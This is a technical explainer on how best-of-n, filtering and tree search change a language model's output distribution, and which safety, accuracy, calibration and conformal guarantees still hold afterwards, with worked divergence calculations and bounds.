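# Whether a language model's guarantee survives choosing among its samples: best-of-n, filtering and tree search

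## What a guarantee on a language model covers, and what selection changes

A language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and produces a reply. The reply usually varies from run to run, because the model computes probabilities and the software around it draws from them at random. A claim that a model is safe, or accurate, or never leaks private data is therefore a claim about how likely various replies are. Evaluators check such claims by sampling from the model in one fixed way, or by calculating with its probabilities. Many deployed systems, however, draw several replies to the same prompt, compare them and show the user only one. The replies that users see then have different probabilities from those the evaluator examined, so a claim that was true before the comparison may be false after it.

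### A probability for every output

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model gives every token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Software called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text. This repeats until the decoder picks a special end marker.

The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of each step in generating it. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for verifying language models, uses the example of a toy model that answers a request to list files with a shell command. It begins with "ls" with probability 0.60 and then stops with probability 0.30, so the complete output "ls" has probability 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18. The longer output "ls -la" has probability 0.30. Repeating this calculation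 for every possible output gives a probability distribution over whole outputs, and each prompt has its own distribution.

The guarantee requires the model's step-by-step probabilities to define a distribution over all finite strings. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) defines a language model as such a distribution, and gives examples where the step-by-step probabilities fail to produce one because some probability goes to texts that never end. A cap on output length removes the problem, and deployed systems normally have one.

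A language model's distribution over continuations is too large to write out in full. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 continuations of 20 tokens. Evaluators therefore know the distribution only from samples or from exploring a small part of the tree of continuations.

### Sampling settings belong to the distribution

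The same weights can yield many distributions, because the decoder has its own settings. The best known is temperature, a number T by which the decoder divides every score before converting the scores to probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal give an example in which a customer-support agent has four candidate tokens, and the least likely one denies the customer's request. With the model's scores unchanged, that token's probability is about 0.001 at T = 0.5, 0.019 at T = 1 and 0.079 at T = 2.

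Temperature never brings a probability to zero, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, but truncation does. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. With k = 3 in the support example, the model cannot deny the request at that step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Greedy decoding truncates the most, since it always takes the most probable token and so puts all the probability on a single output.

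These settings affect what an evaluator sees. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model, sampled on one prompt, produced no harmful outputs at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests five models on 313 harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 outputs drawn per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. Part of that rise may be judging error, because an automated judge labelled the outputs and had 10,000 chances per request to mislabel a harmless output as harmful.

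Raising the temperature usually makes a model's output more harmful, but not in every model, so an evaluator who changes a sampling setting has to measure safety again. *SafeChain* (2025), a study of models that reason at length before answering, found that one model's safety score fell from 30% to below 20% as temperature rose to 1.2, while top-p and top-k made no significant difference. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) also found that temperature had the strongest effect, though top-p and top-k had milder ones. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made every Llama-based model more harmful on average but had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based ones.

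For these reasons "base model" will mean the model as sampled before any selection, with its prompt, temperature and other sampling settings fixed. (Elsewhere the term often means a model before fine-tuning. That sense plays no part here.)

### What a guarantee says

A guarantee starts from a set of outputs that should be rare or impossible, called failures. A test, such as a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human reader, determines which outputs are failures, and the guarantee is only as meaningful as that test. If p is the probability that the base model produces a failure, the guarantee is a statement such as "p is at most one in a million" or "p is zero". It applies to the distribution as a whole, not to any particular reply.

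The certified distribution is the distribution that the guarantee describes, which here is the base model's output distribution on one prompt. Some certifiers let the prompt vary too. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying systems built on language models, gives the example of a response being safe with probability at least 0.99 over a distribution of harm-eliciting prompts. Fixing the prompt makes the arithmetic easier to follow, and selection has the same kind of effect either way.

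Suppose an evaluator draws 3 million independent outputs from a base model on a single prompt and finds no failure. The true failure probability p may still be above zero. The probability of seeing no failure in N draws is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/N, which is one in a million for 3 million draws. If p were any larger, a run with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time, so the evaluator reports, at 95% confidence, that p is at most one in a million. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains how drug-safety practice uses the same "rule of 3" for side effects that no trial participant had. The exact figure depends slightly on convention. Nazeri and colleagues reserve half of the 5% for a lower limit, which would give 1.23 in a million.

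Angell and colleagues note that if each reply has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, a service that answers a million queries a day produces one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%.

The deployer now draws 64 outputs from the base model for each request, scores them with a reward model (a learned function that gives an output a score meant to track its quality), and sends the user the one with the highest score. That output follows the selected distribution, for which nobody has yet reported a failure rate. The problem for the rest of this example is whether "one in a million" still holds and, if not, what replaces it.

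### Ways of selecting

The deployer in the example uses best-of-n, which draws n independent outputs and serves the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling instead draws outputs one at a time until one passes a test, for instance until a program compiles, and serves that one. A component that scores or tests outputs is called a verifier, and it may be an ordinary program or another model.

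Majority vote needs no scorer. The system samples several solutions to a problem and returns one with the most common final answer. This also changes the output distribution. If the base model has two possible answers and gives one of them with probability 0.60, that answer wins a vote among five samples with probability 0.68.

The remaining family of methods selects before the output is complete. The system samples several partial outputs, scores them, drops the weak ones and continues from the rest, and it may repeat this many times before finishing a reply. Classical beam search ranks partial outputs by the model's own probabilities, while newer tree searches use a reward model or verifier. Blockwise best-of-n samples n continuations of a few tokens each, keeps the best one and repeats from there.

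Developers like these methods because they improve a finished model without retraining it, and because checking an answer is often easier than producing a good one. Drawing more samples raises the score, so developers can improve quality by using more computation on a request. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, cite several studies in which best-of-n gained at least as much as reinforcement learning for the same departure from the original model. They also prove that the best of n samples beats a single draw, as judged by the scorer, at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 98.5% for n = 64. Commercial services also sell parallel computation, such as the gpt-5-thinking-pro setting in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

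### The shift in a model with two outputs

Beirami and colleagues give an example in which a base model has two possible outputs, A and B, each with probability 1/2, and the scorer rates A higher. Under best-of-n, the user receives B only if all n draws are B, which happens with probability 1/2^n. That probability is 1/4 with two draws, 1/16 with four, and about 5 × 10^-20 with 64, so with 64 draws the system, for practical purposes, never returns B.

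Selection leaves the model's weights unchanged, and an evaluator who sampled the model directly would still see B in about half of its outputs. Selection makes the system far safer than its guarantee indicates if B is the failure, but raises the failure rate from 50% to nearly 100% if A is. Only the scorer's preference distinguishes these cases, so a guarantee on the base model alone cannot show whether selection has made the system safer.

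Three useful measures of how far selection has moved the distribution all start from the ratio s(y)/b(y), where b(y) is the probability of output y under the base model and s(y) is its probability after selection. With two draws, A's probability rises from 1/2 to 3/4, a ratio of 1.5, and B's falls from 1/2 to 1/4, a ratio of 0.5.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of this ratio over selected outputs, measured in nats. For two draws it is 0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5 = 0.131 nats. Max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio for any output, here ln 1.5 = 0.405. Chi-squared divergence is the sum of (s(y) − b(y))²/b(y) over all outputs, here 0.0625/0.5 + 0.0625/0.5 = 0.25.

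| Draws (n) | Probability of B | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | ln(1 + chi-squared) | Max-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.223 | 0.405 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.459 | 0.766 | 0.569 | 0.629 |
| 64 | 5 × 10^-20 | 0.693 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The extra column puts chi-squared on the same scale as KL divergence and max-divergence. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, show that KL divergence, ln(1 + chi-squared) and max-divergence belong to one family of measures, and that each is at least as large as the one before it. The same limit is therefore strictest when applied to max-divergence and loosest when applied to KL divergence.

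All the measures level off, at ln 2 or at 1, although B keeps getting rarer. This is because they depend mainly on outputs that selection makes more likely, and an output that starts with probability 1/2 can at most double in probability. The probability of a rarer output can grow by a larger factor. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n for a scorer that only passes or fails outputs. Its formula gives the figures above when half of the outputs pass. When only 1% pass, the divergence levels off at 99 instead of 1.

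The measures differ most on rare outputs, and failures in the running example are rare. Suppose selection makes an output with a base probability of one in a million 64 times as likely. Max-divergence is then at least ln 64, or about 4.16, but the output adds only about 0.004 to the chi-squared divergence and about 0.0003 nats to the KL divergence. Selection can therefore make a rare failure much more likely while the KL divergence stays small.

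A deployer who selects among 64 draws should first classify the guarantee, because selection affects a guarantee that failures are impossible differently from a guarantee that they are rare. The next step is to compute how far the selection rule shifts the output distribution and use that shift to bound the failure rate. This bound has to allow for the worst possible scorer, so the deployer then checks whether the actual scorer gives failures higher scores. The deployer can then choose a rule that keeps the shift within limits and, finally, test the outputs that users receive.

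## Classify the guarantee: which kinds can survive selection

Whether a guarantee survives selection depends on its form. A guarantee that the model never produces some output still holds, whatever the scorer prefers, but a guarantee that 90% of answers are right can weaken to almost nothing. The conclusions below assume that the system returns one of the model's samples unchanged. A system that merges several samples or rewrites the selected one can return text that the base model would never produce, and no guarantee on the base model covers that text.

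### Impossible outputs

If the decoder gives a token probability zero, as top-k sampling did with the denial in the customer-support example, no draw can contain that token. The user receives one of the draws, so they never receive the token either. This holds for any number of draws and any scorer, even one that would rank a response with that token first.

A deployer who raises k from 3 to 4 to get more varied drafts makes the denial possible again, but that changes the base model before any selection.

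Sampling cannot establish a claim of this kind. If the failure probability were one in a hundred million, 3 million draws would still contain no failures 97% of the time. An evaluator needs an argument based on the model's output probabilities, such as that the decoder always blocks a token the failure requires.

### Rare failures on one prompt

Most evaluators can only show that failures are rare, and the standard way to do this is with the Clopper-Pearson interval (1934). The evaluator draws N independent outputs and counts the failures. The upper limit is the failure probability at which a count that low or lower would occur only 5% of the time. If there are no failures, the limit is about 3/N at 95% confidence and 4.6/N at 99%. For 3 million draws at 95% confidence, one failure would raise the limit from 1.0 to 1.58 in a million, and four would raise it to 3.05.

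Nazeri and colleagues apply the interval to a fixed prompt, using a "safety oracle" to label each output as harmful or harmless. In their temperature example, computed at 99% confidence, the lower limit stayed at zero for the run with no harmful outputs, while the limits for the run with four harmful outputs jumped abruptly. Because the limits do not tighten steadily, an evaluator who watches them and stops when they look favourable will report too low a figure, so evaluators should fix the number of draws in advance.

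Certificates of this kind take a lot of computation, and each covers only one prompt. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies how often a defence detects each of 50 harmful prompts, using a million samples per prompt, which takes about two weeks on eight GPUs. Its 99% confidence applies to each prompt separately, so if the errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 certificates is wrong could reach 39%. A deployer who wants 95% confidence in all 50 at once can allow each certificate a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which raises the bound from 3/N to 6.9/N.

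Selection weakens an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't remove it. The user can receive a failure only if at least one of the 64 draws is a failure, so the limit rises by a factor of at most 64, to 64 in a million. The confidence remains 95%, because calculating the new limit adds no chance of error beyond the evaluator's 5% risk that the single-draw failure rate p is above one in a million. Rejection sampling needs a different bound because it has no fixed number of draws. Guarantees that compare a model's failures with those of a second model also need a different bound.

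### Proof that a failure can happen

A lower limit on p is useful for showing that a model is not safe. Sampling gives a lower limit of zero until a failure turns up. Nazeri and colleagues get a positive limit by exploring the tree of possible continuations. Each branch has a known probability and complete outputs are mutually exclusive, so p is at least the sum of the probabilities of the harmful outputs found so far. If the oracle's labels are right, this limit holds with certainty, not just at 95% confidence. The method also assumes that an output which has become harmful stays harmful however it continues, so the search can count the full probability of a harmful beginning without exploring its continuations.

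To find harmful branches quickly, the method first compares the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers. It then favours probable branches whose activations more closely resemble those of the harmful examples. If the search favours the wrong branches, the lower limit is weaker but still correct.

On one request for the ingredients of an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, tree search proved that Llama-3.2-3B failed with probability at least 4.25 × 10^-7 at temperature 1.0. Sampling with the same budget found no failures and gave an upper limit of 5.2% on the failure probability. The budget allowed only about 70 short answers, so sampling was unlikely to find such rare failures. Sampling does far better where failures are common. On a prompt about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, Llama-3.1-8B failed in 4.7% of the samples. Sampling gave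 a lower limit of 0.58%, while tree search gave 5 × 10^-16.

Lower limits on the probability of failure do not survive selection in any useful form. If a single draw fails with probability p and the scorer ranks every failure last, best-of-n returns a failure only when all n draws fail, which has probability p^n. With 64 draws, a lower limit of 4.25 × 10^-7 shrinks to about 10^-408. A proof that the base model can fail is therefore no evidence that users will see the failure.

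### Failure rates averaged over prompts

Many evaluations report one failure rate for a whole set of prompts. Selecting among draws does not change which prompts users send, so if the failure probability on each prompt rises by a factor of at most 64, the average rises by at most the same factor.

An average failure rate doesn't show how failures are spread across prompts. A rate of one in a million could mean one in a million on every prompt, or 1% on one prompt in 10,000 and zero on the rest. Suppose the scorer always picks a failure when there is one among the 64 draws. If failures are spread evenly, the rate rises to 64 in a million on every prompt. If they are concentrated, the average rises only to 47 in a million, but users who send one of the failing prompts see a failure 47% of the time.

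Real failure rates do vary this much. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make the rewordings more effective. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer with probability 1.3 × 10^-7 on the original wording and 0.28 on the worst rewording. Three million draws on the original wording would show no failure about two times in three, and when that happened they would support the one-in-a-million certificate. Taking the largest of 25 estimates overstates the risk somewhat, but is unlikely to explain a difference of six orders of magnitude.

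Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, also find that risk is often concentrated in a few queries. They estimate the probability that each query produces a given behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten highest values, on a transformed scale, to larger deployments. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. Their forecasts for the worst query were too low 34% of the time, and an underestimate gives false reassurance.

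An evaluator can guarantee more than an average failure rate, for example that at most one prompt in 1,000 has a failure probability above some level t. This guarantee still holds under best-of-64 if t is replaced by 64t, because choosing among 64 samples multiplies a prompt's failure probability by at most 64.

All of this assumes that the deployed prompts resemble the tested ones, and a guarantee can fail when they don't. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), a confidence threshold was meant to hold errors to 20% on ARC, a set of science questions. With that threshold, Llama-3.1-8B had an error rate of about 50% on TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions.

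### Average scores

Some guarantees are about an average, such as accuracy or a mean helpfulness rating, which selection can raise or lower. Suppose a model gives a right answer, A, half the time and a wrong answer, B, the other half. Best-of-2 raises its accuracy from 50% to 75% if the scorer prefers A, but lowers it to 25% if the scorer prefers B.

A formula in the proofs of Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, covers every such case. Let w be the ratio s(y)/b(y) by which selection changes an output's probability, and let g be the quantity of interest. Then:

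average of g after selection = average of g before + covariance of w and g

The covariance, taken over the base model's outputs, is positive when selection favours outputs with high g. In the example, w is 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so the covariance is 0.25 if A has the higher g and −0.25 if B does. Under best-of-n, w rises with the score, so the average score never falls. This is no evidence about any other quantity, including the one the score is meant to track.

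The base average gives little protection. If quality runs from 0 to 1, selection can multiply its average shortfall from 1 by at most 64. A base average of 0.99 then guarantees an average of only 0.36 after selection, and 0.98 guarantees nothing.

The deployer also can't get the new average from the winning scores, because a high score partly reflects luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this effect when choosing the best-measured of several candidate changes to a system. On fresh data, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by (1 − h²)σκ on average, where σ is the spread of the measured values, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is how far the top candidate typically stands above the mean, in units of σ. For 64 values from a bell curve, κ is about 2.3, so if half of the variance in a reward model's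 scores were noise, the score of the served output would overstate its quality by about 1.2σ. The deployer has to measure quality on served outputs with something other than the scorer.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Selection can break calibration even in the model with two outputs. Suppose the base model is right half of the time and always reports 50% confidence. After selection between two draws, the reported confidence is still 50%, but the accuracy is 75% if the selector always prefers right answers and 25% if it always prefers wrong ones.

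Picking the most confident answer may not help, even when the model is perfectly calibrated. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that makes two guesses at one question and three at another, and exactly one guess at each question is right. The model assigns a confidence of 1/2 to each guess at the first question and 1/3 to each guess at the second. This is perfectly calibrated, but all the guesses at a question get the same confidence, so it can't be used to identify the right one.

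When confidence varies between answers to the same question, selection can favour the inflated reports. Lovén and colleagues study a system that acts without human approval if its reported confidence reaches a threshold. The task's true chance of success is below the threshold, so an accurate report would not let the system act without approval. They measure miscalibration as the squared difference between the reported confidence and that chance, averaged over outputs whose reports reach the threshold. They prove that best-of-n never reduces this average, and that with two or more draws it increases the average unless all those reports are equal.

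The proof applies the covariance formula and needs further assumptions. Scores must have no ties, and the base model must sometimes report confidence above the threshold. Above that threshold, an output with higher confidence must never score lower. If the score rises strictly with confidence across all outputs, each additional draw either worsens the result or leaves it unchanged. For example, suppose the true chance of success is 0.5, the threshold is 0.7, and reported confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Among reports above the threshold, the average squared gap between confidence and the true chance is 0.13 for single draws and 0.235 for the best of 64.

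Lovén and colleagues call this last kind of verifier noiseless, but it ranks outputs perfectly by stated confidence, not by correctness. A verifier that recognised right answers would violate the assumption whenever a wrong answer above the threshold had higher confidence than a right one. The proof also holds the chance of success fixed, so it doesn't account for selection finding better answers.

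In their experiment, the effect of best-of-n on calibration depended on the scorer. They drew up to 32 answers from Qwen-2.5-7B on each of 100 tasks, took confidence from the token probabilities, and measured the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). For a single draw this error was about 0.55. A selector that knew the right answers and minimised the error lowered it to 0.27. Adding a large bonus for confidence above the threshold raised it to 0.39, still better than a single draw. A selector that could not see the right answers, and so favoured extreme confidence, produced an error of 0.60. Best-of-n therefore does not always harm calibration, but a deployer cannot assume that it leaves calibration intact.

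### Conformal coverage

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a stated probability, such as 90%. The evaluator takes calibration questions with known answers, scores how badly each right answer fits the model's predictions, and sets a threshold that about 90% of these scores fall below. For a new question, the system returns every answer that scores below the threshold. The guarantee holds only on average over cases, and only if the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that shuffling them together would not change any probabilities.

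The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that coverage may fall short on cases selected using the data. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a drug-discovery analysis in which prediction sets with a nominal miss rate of 1% missed the truth for more than 30% of the compounds that looked promising.

That analysis selected among compounds, whereas best-of-n selects among answers to one question. The effect is similar if the evaluator calibrated on single draws, since the winner of 64 is not a typical draw. A guarantee that 90% of single draws are right can hold for two models that selection affects differently. If each draw on every question independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the scorer ranks wrong answers above right ones, the best of 64 is right about 0.1% of the time. If the model is always right on 90% of questions and always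 wrong on the others, accuracy stays at 90% after selection.

Jin and Ren restore coverage by recalibrating only on the calibration cases that the rule would also have selected in place of the new case. Their method works for any rule that ignores the order of the calibration data. For best-of-64, the deployer can simply run the same selection on every calibration question and set the threshold from the served outputs, so the guarantee covers the whole pipeline.

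Recalibration cannot recover a correct answer that the model never sampled. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) builds its prediction sets from sampled answers, so its coverage cannot exceed the share of questions for which the samples include a correct answer. Its guarantee covers only those questions. The guarantee also requires the sampled answers to be exchangeable, so a deployer who changes the number of samples has to calibrate again.

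### Verdicts

| Guarantee on the base model | After selection | What to recompute |
|---|---|---|
| This output is impossible | Holds unchanged | Nothing, if the sampling settings stay the same |
| Failures have probability at most p on this prompt | Holds with a weaker limit | The limit, from the number of draws or the measured shift |
| Failures have probability at least some positive amount | Can shrink to almost nothing | The failure rate on served outputs |
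| Failures have probability at most p on average over prompts | Holds with the same weakening | The limit, and the rates on the worst prompts |
| The average score is at least some value | Can move either way | The average on served outputs, using a measure other than the scorer |
| Stated confidence matches accuracy | Can break | Confidence against accuracy on served outputs |
| Prediction sets contain the right answer 90% of the time | Can break | The threshold, from calibration questions put through the same selection |

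## Compute the distribution and KL divergence of best-of-n

The output distribution of best-of-n has an exact formula. To compute the probability that a user receives a particular output, a deployer needs the probability that a single draw from the base model scores lower than that output, and the probability that it scores the same or lower.

### The probability of each output

Call the output y. Let F be the probability that a single draw scores at most as high as y, and let F⁻ be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n draws scores at most as high as y only if all n draws do. The draws are independent, so this has probability F^n. By the same reasoning, the best draw scores strictly lower than y with probability (F⁻)^n. If no two outputs share a score, the difference is the probability that y wins:

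s(y) = F^n − (F⁻)^n

Beirami and colleagues prove this for models with finitely many possible outputs, which a cap on length guarantees. If several outputs share a score, the formula gives their combined probability. Each output's share of it is proportional to its base probability, as long as the system breaks ties without regard to content.

Suppose a base model has four possible replies, W, X, Y and Z, ranked from lowest to highest score, and the system serves the highest-scoring of four draws.

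| Reply | Base probability | F | F^4 | (F⁻)^4 | Selected probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0256 | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.064 |
| X | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2401 | 0.0256 | 0.2145 | 0.715 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6561 | 0.2401 | 0.4160 | 2.080 |
| Z | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.6561 | 0.3439 | 3.439 |

W was the most common reply and now reaches about one user in 39. Z has the highest score, but users still receive Y more often, because four draws miss Z 66% of the time. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the last column, weighted by the selected probabilities:

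0.0256 × ln 0.064 + 0.2145 × ln 0.715 + 0.4160 × ln 2.080 + 0.3439 × ln 3.439 = 0.587 nats

The calculation uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that scores Z slightly above Y produces the same distribution as one that scores Z far above Y.

Nobody can list F for every output of a real model, but a ranked sample can stand in for it. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes how to do this for a version of GPT-3 that answers questions by browsing the web. The method draws N answers, where N is at least n, and sorts them by score. It then weights each answer by the share of all possible groups of n in which that answer would have won. With N = 128 and n = 64, the top answer gets a weight of 0.5, the second 0.252 and the third 0.126. The weighted average of any other measurement of these answers is an unbiased estimate of that measurement's average after selection,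 and the same N answers work for every n up to N. Nakano and colleagues used the weights to average the ratings of a second reward model, which predicted human preferences well for n up to 64. They expected it to be too optimistic for much larger n.

### Where log n − (n−1)/n comes from

We can place the outputs end to end on a line from 0 to 1, from lowest score to highest, giving each a length equal to its base probability. Drawing from the base model is then the same as picking a point on the line uniformly at random and returning the output it lands on. Best-of-n picks n points this way and returns the output at the rightmost one.

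The rightmost point lies to the left of a position v with probability v^n, so its probability density at v is n × v^(n−1). A single draw has density 1 everywhere, so selection multiplies the probability at position v by n × v^(n−1). With 64 draws, this factor is 64 at the top of the ranking, 1 at v = 0.936, and about 7 × 10^-18 at the median.

If every output takes up a very short stretch of the line, the factor hardly changes within a stretch. The KL divergence is then the average of ln(n × v^(n−1)) over the position of the winner:

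KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln v)

The average of ln v is the integral of n × v^(n−1) × ln v from 0 to 1, which equals −1/n. This gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence of best-of-n is less than ln n, which is the divergence of a system that always serves an output from the top 1/n of the ranking. Best-of-n is less selective than that system. With 64 draws, the winner falls outside the top 1/64 more than a third of the time, and the divergence is almost one nat below ln 64.

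| Draws (n) | ln n | KL formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 |
| 1000 | 6.91 | 5.91 |

For large n, each doubling of the number of draws adds only about 0.69 nats to the KL divergence, so reaching a large divergence takes very many draws. Hilton and Gao (2022), in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, calculate that best-of-n would need around 60,000 draws to reach 10 nats. In their summarisation work, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall.

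### An upper bound, not an equality

For several years researchers treated this formula as the exact divergence. Stiennon and colleagues gave it in a footnote to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning for improving a model's summaries. Hilton and Gao stated it with the condition that the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single output has positive probability. No language model satisfies this condition, because every text it can produce has positive probability. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) lists both works, WebGPT and several others as having assumed the formula was exact.

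Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Suppose an output takes up the stretch of the line from a to c. Its base probability is c − a and its selected probability is c^n − a^n. The formula treats every point in the stretch separately, and the factor n × v^(n−1) is larger at the right end than at the left. The user, however, sees only which output won, and not where in its stretch the winning point fell. The true KL divergence therefore uses a single ratio for the whole stretch, (c^n − a^n)/(c − a). For each output, the formula exceeds the true contribution by

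(c^n − a^n) × (KL divergence between the winning point's position within the stretch and a uniformly random position there)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the formula can overestimate the true value but never underestimates it. In the example with four replies, it gives 0.636 nats, while the true value is 0.587. X accounts for 0.022 nats of this 0.049-nat gap, and Z, which covers only a short interval, accounts for 0.001.

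The gap between the formula and the true divergence can be much larger. In Beirami and colleagues' example with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence levels off at ln 2 (0.693 nats), while the formula gives 3.17 nats at 64 draws and 5.91 at 1,000, and grows without limit.

How close the formula comes depends on how often the base model repeats itself. Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap is at most

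2n(n − 1) × (probability that two draws are identical)

If no output has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so the formula is nearly exact when n²δ is small. For 64 draws, the gap is below 0.01 nats if no output has a probability above about 1.2 in a million. A 20-token reply is below that level if each token has a probability of one half, so the formula is usually accurate for long, varied replies. The gap is also at most four times the expected number of identical pairs among the n draws, so a deployer can estimate this limit by counting duplicates. An average of one identical pair per 400 batches of 64 corresponds to a gap of at most 0.01 nats.

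The formula is looser for short factual answers. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on four prompts, including "What is the capital of France?" They used two scorers, one that gave higher scores to replies that were more probable under the model and one that gave higher scores to shorter replies. On the prompts that left little room for variety, the formula was already loose at about 20 draws.

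Mroueh proved the same upper bound in a different way that also covers scorers that give different outputs the same score. The proof uses the data-processing inequality, a standard result that applying the same processing to two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Here, the processing turns a position on the line into an output. If it is reversible, the KL divergence is unchanged and the formula is exact. Reversibility requires infinitely many possible outputs, a different score for each, and scores that vary continuously with no gaps.

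Because the correction lowers the KL divergence, a system that was kept within a KL limit using the formula is still within it. Published comparisons that used the formula made best-of-n look slightly worse than it is.

### Estimating the true value

When the formula is loose, a deployer may want a better figure. The estimator that Beirami and colleagues propose needs only the base probability of the output that won, written ε, which is the product of the token probabilities the model computed while generating it. Let q = (1 − ε)^n, the probability that n draws all miss an output of that probability. Then

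estimate = q × [ln n + (n − 1) × ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/ε)

The first term treats everything below the winner as divided into infinitely small pieces, as the simple formula does. The second treats the winner as a single block at the top of the line. The deployer repeats the selection many times and averages the results.

With two equally likely outputs and 64 draws, this gives the correct value, 0.693 nats. In the example with four replies and four draws, the average estimate is 0.622, which is modestly closer to the true 0.587 than the formula's 0.636.

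Beirami and colleagues prove that the estimate never exceeds the simple formula. They also prove that the estimate is an upper bound on the true divergence if ε is the probability of the highest-scoring output the model can produce. A deployer doesn't know that output and has to use the probability of each run's winner instead. In that case, they only conjecture that the average estimate is an upper bound. They found no exception in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases, but a deployer who needs a proven limit should use ln n − (n − 1)/n.

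Individual estimates can also vary a lot. In one of their constructed examples, the highest-scoring output has a probability of one in 10,000 and four other outputs split the remaining probability equally. With 10,000 draws, a run that finds the rare output gives an estimate of 8.18 nats and a run that misses it gives 1.39, while the true value is 5.67. A deployer who averages only a few runs could get an estimate well below the true value.

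Other work extends these results to softened forms of best-of-n, which sometimes return a sample that did not score highest. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) bounds the KL divergence of these softened forms, and *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives a tighter estimate.

### Other measures of the shift

Mroueh's argument works for any divergence that obeys the data-processing inequality. The bound is always the divergence's value in the limit of infinitely fine outputs, where the ratio at position v is n × v^(n−1).

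Chi-squared divergence shows how the calculation goes. It is the average, over outputs of the base model, of the squared difference between the ratio and 1. A base output's position is uniform between 0 and 1, so the bound is the average of

(n × v^(n−1) − 1)² = n² × v^(2n−2) − 2n × v^(n−1) + 1

Over that range, the three terms average n²/(2n − 1), −2 and 1. Their sum, n²/(2n − 1) − 1, simplifies to (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). For four draws this is 1.29, compared with a true value of 1.20 in the example with four replies.

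| Measure | Upper bound for best-of-n | n = 4 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | ln n − (n−1)/n | 0.636 | 3.17 |
| Chi-squared divergence | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 1.29 | 31.3 |
| Rényi divergence of order α | ln(n^α/(α(n−1)+1))/(α−1) | 0.827 for α = 2 | 3.47 for α = 2 |
| Total variation | (1/n)^(1/(n−1)) − (1/n)^(n/(n−1)) | 0.472 | 0.921 |
| Hellinger distance | 2(1−√n)²/(n+1) | 0.400 | 1.51 |
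| KL divergence with the two distributions swapped | n − 1 − ln n | 1.61 | 58.8 |

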